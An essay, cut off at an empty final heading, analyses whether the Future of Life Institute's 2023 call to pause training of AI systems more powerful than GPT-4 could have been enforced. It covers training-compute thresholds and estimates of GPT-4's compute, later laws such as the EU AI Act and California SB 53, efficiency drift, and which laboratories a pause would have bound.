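# Could the 2023 Pause on AI Systems More Powerful than GPT-4 Have Been Enforced?

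## What the letter demanded and why critics called it unenforceable

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about two weeks before the letter became news. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000.

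No pause took place. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead" six months later. After a year, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the AI corporations had, if anything, sped up.

The companies carried on, but whether anyone could have made them stop depends on exactly what FLI asked for and how much of it someone outside a laboratory could have checked.

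### Training runs, compute and FLOP

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the program that uses them. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text for weeks or months. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. At the end, the company has a model that it can sell, study or keep to itself. Further training, called post-training, usually follows and shapes how the model answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training.

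Compute is the amount of calculation used in a training run, or the hardware that supplies it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^14 operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. Twice as many chips would perform the same number in 50 days. An outsider therefore needs to know how many chips were working, how fast, and for how long to calculate the size of a run.

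Developers spend heavily on compute because they can predict part of the improvement it brings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) relates a finished model's loss (its prediction error), L, to its training compute, C, by the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI estimated the constants a, b and c from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A forecast made with the fitted formula shortly after GPT-4's training began accurately predicted its final loss.

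Specific skills were harder to predict. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of programming problems, but it also described a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A laboratory can therefore know how large a training run will be but only partly predict the resulting model's capabilities, which FLI used to define its demand.

### The operative sentences

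Most of the letter argues that advanced AI is dangerous and that nobody is managing it with enough care. Three sentences state the demand. FLI called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months the training ...". It added that the pause "should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

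Here, a pause is a halt that the laboratories adopt themselves, and a moratorium is one that a government imposes. FLI wanted a pause, with a moratorium as the fallback if the laboratories did not act "quickly", but it set no deadline. It also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", which are separate requirements. A laboratory could have met the first with a press release, but to meet the second it would have had to let an outside party confirm that its chips were being used for something other than the paused training.

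The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but newspapers reported it a week later, after the embargoed text had leaked on social media. FLI later counted the six-month pause as running from 22 March to 22 September.

WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a version of the letter in which the pause covered systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". The published letter lacks those words, and a note under the article mentions an error in an earlier draft. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the magazine that the company was not then training GPT-5. If she was right, OpenAI, the letter's best-known target, had no GPT-5 run to halt when the request arrived. Nobody outside the company had an obvious way to confirm her statement, and a pause would have depended on many statements like it.

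FLI asked for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI research in general. It described the pause as a step back from a race towards ever-larger and less predictable models, and wanted developers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. It also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

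FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers, in parallel, on a list of governance measures:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
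- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that FLI expected.

A regulator would need several items on this list to police a pause, but FLI asked for the pause to start immediately and for the means of supervising it to come later.

FLI cited OpenAI's own words to justify the pause. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, dated 24 February, a month before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), wrote that at some point "it may be important to get independent review before starting to ...". He added that the most advanced efforts might need "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".) FLI quoted the passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

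The two positions are further apart than the reply suggests. FLI wanted an immediate stop. Altman had described a future agreement to slow the growth of compute, which would still allow each model to be larger than the last, and he named no event that would trigger it. But in the same paragraph he favoured several measures that enforcement would require: independent audits before release, public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and insight for major governments into runs above a certain scale. He had endorsed some outside scrutiny of training, so OpenAI could hardly have called it absurd in principle.

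### What outsiders knew about GPT-4

A rule against systems more powerful than GPT-4 needs a description of GPT-4, and OpenAI had published only a partial one. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives exam results, including a score in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models, trained on public and licensed data. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

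Even the graphs of the scaling experiments show compute only as a ratio, with GPT-4 set to 1. Readers can see that one of the test models used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much compute either model used. When FLI itself charted GPT-4 against other models, it had to rely on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch.

Little of this changed afterwards. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in the university's transparency index for AI models, still lists the size of GPT-4's training data as undisclosed. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reports that Altman later put the cost of training at more than $100 million, but the number of operations can't be calculated precisely from the cost.

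A rival laboratory that wanted to obey the letter would thus have had to guess where the line was. It could have compared its model with GPT-4 on public tests, but only after training a model to test, and training was what the letter sought to pause. OpenAI could have given an auditor the figures in confidence. The company wrote in the report that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further technical details with additional third parties. It withheld the figures out of commercial secrecy and some caution about safety, and an authority with the power to demand records could have obtained them.

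### How FLI narrowed the demand

On 31 March, two days after the first wave of press coverage, the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The FAQs restate the demand in more modest terms, and each change makes it easier to imagine the demand as a rule.

FLI's follow-up document changed "more powerful than GPT-4" to "larger than GPT-4". FLI answered the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful" means by saying that researchers mostly treat total training compute as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It didn't specify the threshold. It also narrowed the pause's target from "all AI labs" to "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability", and referred to frontier runs by the largest development efforts. FLI confirmed that systems already on the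 market could stay there, which the letter had only implied.

These clarifications were improvements, because an inspector could in principle check a cap on the compute of a few companies' training runs but not a ban on "power". However, they came from FLI alone, while thousands of people had signed the vaguer letter. FLI staff had written that letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The FAQ opened with a warning from FLI that it did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views and would keep changing.

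FLI also had modest expectations for the six months. It hoped mainly that the competing companies would use the time to coordinate, and wrote that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The Future of Life Institute followed the letter with a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April and revised on 19 April. The brief made seven recommendations to governments: mandatory third-party auditing and certification, regulated access to computing power, capable national AI agencies, liability for harm caused by AI, measures to prevent and track model leaks, more funding for technical safety research, and standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

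FLI's seven recommendations do not include a moratorium. The closest is a proposal to require developers to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power. FLI offered the recommendations whether or not the laboratories paused, and acknowledged that six months might be too short to carry them out in full. It said a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers caught up.

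That is a sensible reason to want a pause, but to enforce one, governments would have needed the agencies, tracking and audits from the first day, and FLI expected them to exist only after the pause ended.

### The first objections

Critics noticed the gap before either follow-up document existed. In its report on the letter, WIRED observed that FLI had called for a verifiable halt without suggesting how to verify one. The magazine also thought a government moratorium was unlikely within six months.

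James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell University, made a related complaint in *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story published on 29 March and carried by the public broadcaster GBH. He called a pause "a good idea" but found the letter vague and said that it "doesn't take the regulatory problems seriously". He also thought it hypocritical of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for the faulty AI in its self-driving cars.

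Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, went further, telling TechTarget that talk of making AI systems stop was "neither helpful nor realistic" and would distract from making them safe. She argued largely that the letter's scenarios were far removed from what language models can do. Someone could accept that judgement about the danger and still believe a halt was enforceable, just as Grimmelmann wanted a pause but doubted there were means to enforce it. Only his objection bears on enforcement, and it applies even if the danger is real.

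The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came close to granting that objection. When the six months ran out, Aguirre said in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that leaders needed both the technical and the legal capability to halt development, adding, "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." He was arguing for building them, but his statement also means that in March 2023 FLI had asked governments to impose a pause that, by its own account, they had no means to enforce.

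"Unenforceable" can cover several different defects, some of which better drafting would cure and some of which need inspectors or a statute. A rule that somebody could enforce would have needed five things:

1. A line between permitted and forbidden training, drawn in a quantity that a developer can work out before the run starts and an inspector can check afterwards.
2. A list of those bound, or a test that produces one, so that no company can claim the rule was meant for somebody else.
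3. A means of detection good enough that a laboratory training in secret would expect to get caught.
4. An authority with the legal power to order a stop and to punish whoever ignores the order.
5. An end condition, with someone to judge whether the laboratories have met it. Six months was only a minimum, and in the brief FLI described a pause lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

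## What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

To comply with the letter, a lab had to know which properties of its model to compare with GPT-4's. The Future of Life Institute's policy brief called for a pause on the "most resource-intensive" experiments, those that would further "scale up the size and general capabilities" of the most powerful systems. Resources, size and capabilities don't always increase together, so a rule would have had to specify which one counted. Training a small model can take more compute than training a large one, and one of two models trained with the same compute can be much more capable.

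### Size, compute and capability

FLI's phrase "larger than GPT-4", read literally, refers to the number of parameters. A developer settles that number before training begins, and an inspector could later read it from the model's files. (Some designs make even this ambiguous: they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they have a total size and a smaller active size.)

But a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B likewise beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. A laboratory could also easily get around a cap on size by training a smaller model on more text.

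Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. The developer has to plan it in advance, since it determines how many chips to book and for how long. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list among the main advantages of this measure for a regulator that a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing proprietary details. They also think it is hard to cheat, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

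The letter's signatories were worried about capability, which anyone with access to a finished model can test, but a ban on training needs an answer before the model is finished. A laboratory could in principle test the model periodically during training and stop once it matched GPT-4. But that rule would allow most of the training run, and post-training would improve the model further. Forecasts from smaller models aren't reliable enough either. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss well but its individual skills only in part, and Hooker concludes from the wider research that nobody is good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they exclude them as a first filter because the results come too late.

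Whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 also depends on the test. A new model might score higher than GPT-4 on programming but lower on law, and the letter gave no method for combining the two results.

Compute is therefore the only reading that a laboratory could apply before a training run and that had much to do with a system's power. Using it required a figure for the compute used to train GPT-4.

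### Putting a number on GPT-4

For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If the model goes through the same text more than once, its tokens count each time.

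Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI gives in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Meta published both numbers, so anyone can check the calculation.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count or the size of its training dataset, but training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, then scales the result down because large training runs typically achieve only 30–50% of peak speed. Using rough values for GPT-4's hardware and training time from secondhand reports, Epoch estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

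FLI had the data to work out a similar number in April 2023. It wrote in its brief that GPT-4 had used an estimated 700% more compute than the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and 7,000% more than GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. An increase of 7,000% means 71 times as much, or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. FLI could have set the line at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in its FAQ or brief. This would have been somewhat arbitrary, but a laboratory could have used it.

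Nobody outside OpenAI could show that this figure was GPT-4's actual training compute. Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they may be, and it uses GPT-4 as the example of its weakest grade, "Speculative", for which the 90% interval is a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26, which is more than Epoch's estimate for any model on its list. The list also labels the GPT-4 figure "low-precision". The true value is probably much nearer the middle, but a company planning a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could still have argued in good faith that it was below the threshold.

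Inflection, an American start-up, publicly compared its training compute with GPT-4's, and the result shows how awkward such comparisons are. It said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its previous model. Because the new model outperformed that one, Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute and recorded 1.0 × 10^25. If the new model did use that much, and both of Inflection's statements are right, GPT-4 must have taken at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is possible, but Inflection may also have counted compute differently or guessed GPT-4's total, since OpenAI had not published one.

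Outsiders face the same difficulty with a model they suspect of crossing the line. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that would produce the suspect model's score. When Epoch checked the method by hiding known values and predicting them, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator using it to enforce a line at 10^25 would have wrongly accused the developer of crossing it.

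An error of that size would have mattered for the pause. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, is one of the first models that Epoch places clearly above GPT-4, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 times GPT-4's figure. Epoch based that estimate partly on test scores and partly on what it knew of Google's hardware, and labels it low-precision. Public information would not have been enough to prove that Google had breached the pause.

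An authority that can demand records avoids most of this problem, and it could publish a round number without disclosing any company's logs. GPT-4's secrecy was therefore a serious defect in a voluntary pause among rivals but a much smaller one in a government moratorium.

### The critics on where the line lay

In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an April 2023 Brookings commentary, John Villasenor raised the problem of where to draw the line. He asked what the size threshold would be, which metric would capture size, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write the rule without loopholes. He also asked whether a moratorium would cover only training, or also the development of related techniques that might make it possible to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

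FLI's FAQ, which Villasenor mentioned, had already answered his question about the metric by suggesting training compute. The proposal did not set a threshold or say who would measure compute, but competent drafting could fill both gaps, and legislators later did so. His question about related techniques is harder. A pause that covers only large training runs lets researchers spend six months learning to do more with small ones, so they will get further with the same chips when it ends. Extending the pause to efficiency research would restrict ordinary university work and break FLI's promise not to stop AI research in general. The FAQ did not address this problem.

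Speaking by video to an event at MIT in April 2023, Sam Altman said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", Digital Trends reported. His criticism was somewhat hypocritical, since the company he headed was withholding the relevant figures. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the 22-word statement on extinction risk he signed the next month was hardly more nuanced.

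He did say, according to The Decoder (2023), that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that FLI had left out. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which gave the model access to the internet, to code and to other companies' services. If "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to training, it doesn't cover plugins, because they let people do more with the underlying model without changing it.

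Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had built a broader case on the same observation. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that over the previous six months larger models had stopped being the main source of new usefulness and capability. Developers were getting more from chaining models together and connecting them to other software. Costs were dropping fast, the know-how was widespread, and people were compressing models to fit on consumer machines. Their example was a 4-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air and that they judged to be in the same class as GPT-3. They called containing such models "a non-starter".

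They were also sceptical of the evidence for GPT-4's power. OpenAI had advertised its exam results, but they thought a test designed for people was weak evidence of how useful a language model is in the real world. If they are right, the capability reading fails even as a description of GPT-4, besides coming too late.

The Future of Life Institute's answer has to be pieced together from its FAQ and its brief. In the FAQ, it had qualified its case for compute as a proxy with the word "currently". In the brief, it granted that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed in future, but expected that training "the most powerful AI systems" would probably remain too expensive for all but the richest developers.

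Narayanan and Kapoor were describing a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper until a laptop can handle it. FLI's reply was about the frontier, which keeps advancing and stays expensive. Both can be true, but the letter set its limit at a fixed level, that of GPT-4. The MacBook example concerns a model far below that level, so it did not show that anyone could get around the limit in 2023. It was a warning about what would happen if the limit stayed the same for several years.

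### The numbers that laws adopted

In October 2023, seven months after the letter, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a numerical threshold, requiring developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California used the 10^26 threshold again that September in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. All three measures use training compute to decide which developers must give the authorities information and take precautions, but none forbids a training run.

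| Rule | Line | Relative to Epoch's figure for GPT-4 | Does fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations | about 5 times | No rule given |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | about half | Yes, along with synthetic data generation |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | about 5 times | Yes, along with reinforcement learning and other material modifications |

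A pause using the European threshold would have forbidden some training runs smaller than GPT-4's. The American threshold would have allowed a model with almost five times GPT-4's compute, and Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model had yet reached that threshold. She also observed that none of the policies includes a reason for choosing its number over a higher or lower one.

In Europe, at least, legislators didn't rely on the 10^25 threshold alone. In guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the European Commission restates the presumption and adds that it may also designate models itself. The rules can therefore still cover a model that stays below 10^25 and turns out to be dangerous, which the letter had no provision for.

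The effect of a pause would depend heavily on whether fine-tuning counted toward the compute limit. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation used to enhance a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a moratorium had used the same method and set its limit at exactly GPT-4's compute, OpenAI could not have fine-tuned GPT-4 at all, since the first additional step would have exceeded the limit. Yet FLI wanted laboratories to spend the six months making existing systems safer and more accurate, and fine-tuning is one of the main ways to do that.

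Leaving fine-tuning out has the opposite problem, because it could allow models more powerful than GPT-4. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a laboratory could have used the same compute as GPT-4 in its main training run, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and ended up with a model that performed as though it had used about 1 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

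They nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws used to justify a compute threshold describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The most it added in any case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Many downstream companies also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring the total. Epoch AI reports that discussions in Europe were heading for a compromise in which a fine-tuned version counts separately only if it significantly changes the original model's level of risk. That test is sensible for a regulator with time to look at each case, but it requires the kind of judgement about risk that a compute threshold was meant to avoid initially.

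### How far the line drifts

A fixed compute threshold stops corresponding to a fixed level of capability as algorithms become more efficient, because developers need less compute to reach the same level. Epoch's researchers have estimated that, for language models, the compute required halves roughly every eight months, close to a threefold efficiency gain a year.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. Matching GPT-4 would then take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, down from about 2.1 × 10^25. A cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second (10,000 chips at 10^14 each) would need about nine days instead of eight months.

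| Time after GPT-4 | Compute for GPT-4's capability, at a threefold gain a year |
|---|---|
| At the start | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 months | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 year | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 years | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 years | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |

If the law still allows 10^26 FLOP after three years of threefold efficiency gains, a developer can achieve with it what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, nearly 130 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Over three years, the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 8 at a twofold gain a year, and by a factor of 64 at a fourfold gain.

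Over the six-month pause that FLI asked for, though, the drift comes to a factor of only about 1.7, far less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's figure. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have meant much the same thing in September 2023 as in March. If the pause had lasted until laboratories could show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which might have taken years, the authorities would have had to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep it at GPT-4's level.

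A steady rate also hides sudden jumps, including a large one from post-training. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra compute began to improve models at least as much in post-training as in pre-training. Epoch estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies from one test to another.

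OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP), although GPT-5 performed better on useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had applied the new post-training methods to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

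If FLI had published its letter in the spring of 2025 and asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.5, as measured by compute, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 without breaking the rule. This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and the pattern extends beyond those two models. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the ground that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute", but that was no longer true by 2025.

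Costs also fell, as the two critics had said. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4, and cites comments from Anthropic that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Altman had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

But they were wrong if they meant large amounts of compute would stop mattering. Epoch counted only the final training run. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. A cap on a laboratory's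 total compute over six months, including experiments, would have been much harder to satisfy through clever post-training than a cap on the final run.

The growth of post-training also weakens Heim and Koessler's case for leaving it out of the compute count. Ignoring it was reasonable when it added only 1% to the compute used in the main training run. But according to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers are increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the main run's compute to 100% in eight months.

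Developers have other ways to gain capability under a training threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical means for policing AI chips, discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets comparable capabilities with much less compute. It is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total, a question Epoch also raises about synthetic data. Counting it would require a developer who learns from a rival's model to know the rival's figures. Otherwise, a laboratory that already has one very large model can produce a series of strong small ones beneath the threshold.

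The same review covers inference compute, which a finished model uses when it answers. A user can get better results without more training by having the model reason for longer, or by having it generate many answers and keeping the best. Thresholds based on training compute don't count this extra computation. It also makes outsiders' estimates of training compute from test scores unreliable. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 this way because part of their performance comes from computation done after training.

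Data centers have grown so much that a training run of GPT-4's size is now unremarkable. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could do more than 20 such runs a month. He expected another site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

### Whether to use compute at all

Hooker draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of evidence, writing that compute thresholds as governments have implemented them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data, better training methods and inference compute all improve models without showing up in the FLOP count. The harms already documented, such as toxic output and leaked memorised data, occur in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

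Hooker also objects that lawmakers have not specified what a FLOP is. Some developers count a multiplication and an addition done together as one operation, while Epoch counts them as two. The same training run could therefore count as 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the first convention, below the European threshold, and 1.6 × 10^25 under the second, above it. Modern chips can also calculate much faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch does not adjust for that. Hooker expects developers to exploit such gaps as soon as the count decides who has to comply.

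Heim and Koessler, whose paper is partly a reply to her, accept that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They doubt that this matters much, because training compute is growing about fourfold a year and small differences soon become unimportant. That seems right for a permanent reporting rule, but less so for FLI's six-month pause. Compute doubles in six months at that rate, so a disagreement over a factor of two would be as large as all the growth the pause was meant to prevent. The drafter would have to specify a method, which would take one sentence.

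Their larger point is that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer inspection, after which capability tests and risk assessments determine what the developer has to do. They say compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures are ultimately required, except for precautionary measures that regulators can lift if they prove unnecessary.

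The pause would have relied on compute alone, since any training run above the threshold had to stop, whatever the model was like. The main defenders of compute thresholds therefore don't support FLI's demand as a lasting arrangement. A six-month pause might still fit their exception as a temporary precaution, but only if someone could examine the models at the end and lift the pause.

Hooker proposes a threshold reset each year at a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures so that not everything depends on compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, also recommends dynamic thresholds. Hooker led Cohere's research arm, and the company has an interest in the outcome because it sells language models. A moving percentile would keep a reporting rule aimed at the most advanced systems. It would suit a ban less well, because a laboratory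 can't know before it starts training where its model will rank among those of the coming year. The regulator would have to fix the number in advance from the previous year's models.

People who agree that thresholds should move disagree about the direction. One reason to lower them is that better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. A reason to raise them is that more models may exceed them than some governments can supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Heim and Koessler list both considerations and conclude that the right direction isn't obvious. But a rule meant to hold capability at GPT-4's level would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, and each reduction would bring in more and smaller developers.

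Regulators and their advisers have generally accepted that the thresholds will need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urges policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary.

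The Commission has been slow to use that power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. The threshold dated from 2023, so by then it had gone unchanged for about five times as long as FLI's pause was supposed to last.

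## Who would have had to stop, and whether they would do so voluntarily

FLI wanted "all key actors" to join the pause, but it didn't name any. A handful of companies might reach an agreement where hundreds would not, so the chances of a voluntary pause depended heavily on how many organisations could have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. To perform that many between 22 March and 22 September 2023, a laboratory would have needed roughly 13,000 chips, each performing 10^14 operations per second without a break. It would also have needed money and experienced staff. OpenAI credited more than 200 people in its report on GPT-4.

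### The pool in spring 2023

OpenAI met all three conditions, using computers that Microsoft, its main investor, had built for it. Google designed its own AI chips, and in April it merged its two main research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Meta was completing a cluster of 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At the speed assumed above, that cluster could have matched GPT-4's compute in about five months, although Llama 2, which Meta released in July, used only about 4% as much. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees, had the expertise and rented its chips. In an investor pitch that leaked in April, it proposed training a model with on the order of 10^25 operations and expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months.

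In China, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had the money and engineers for a very large training run. Since October 2022, American export rules had barred Nvidia from selling them its best AI chips, but they could still buy a version with slower connections between chips. The rules made such a run harder and more expensive but did not rule it out.

That comes to eight or nine organisations, depending on whether one counts Microsoft separately from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute was about right when it said its demand was addressed to "a very small pool of actors".

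Villasenor disagreed in a Brookings commentary. He expected a moratorium to rely on companies and universities certifying that they were not doing prohibited work, and he saw no easy way to list everyone who would have to certify. His objection is strong if the rule covers AI research broadly. But a threshold near GPT-4's compute would not affect universities, because none had anything close to 13,000 suitable chips to spare for six months.

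The list would have gone out of date quickly, though. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter. Inflection, then about a year old, raised $1.3 billion in June. When Epoch AI later searched for large models, it counted xAI among seven developers known to have enough hardware to train them. xAI's Grok-3 has the highest compute estimate in the results, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 22 times GPT-4's, yet a list of key actors written in March 2023 could easily have left xAI out. A drafter could avoid this problem by applying the pause to any developer that crosses the threshold and using a list of names only to decide whom to inspect first.

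### What a pause would have stopped

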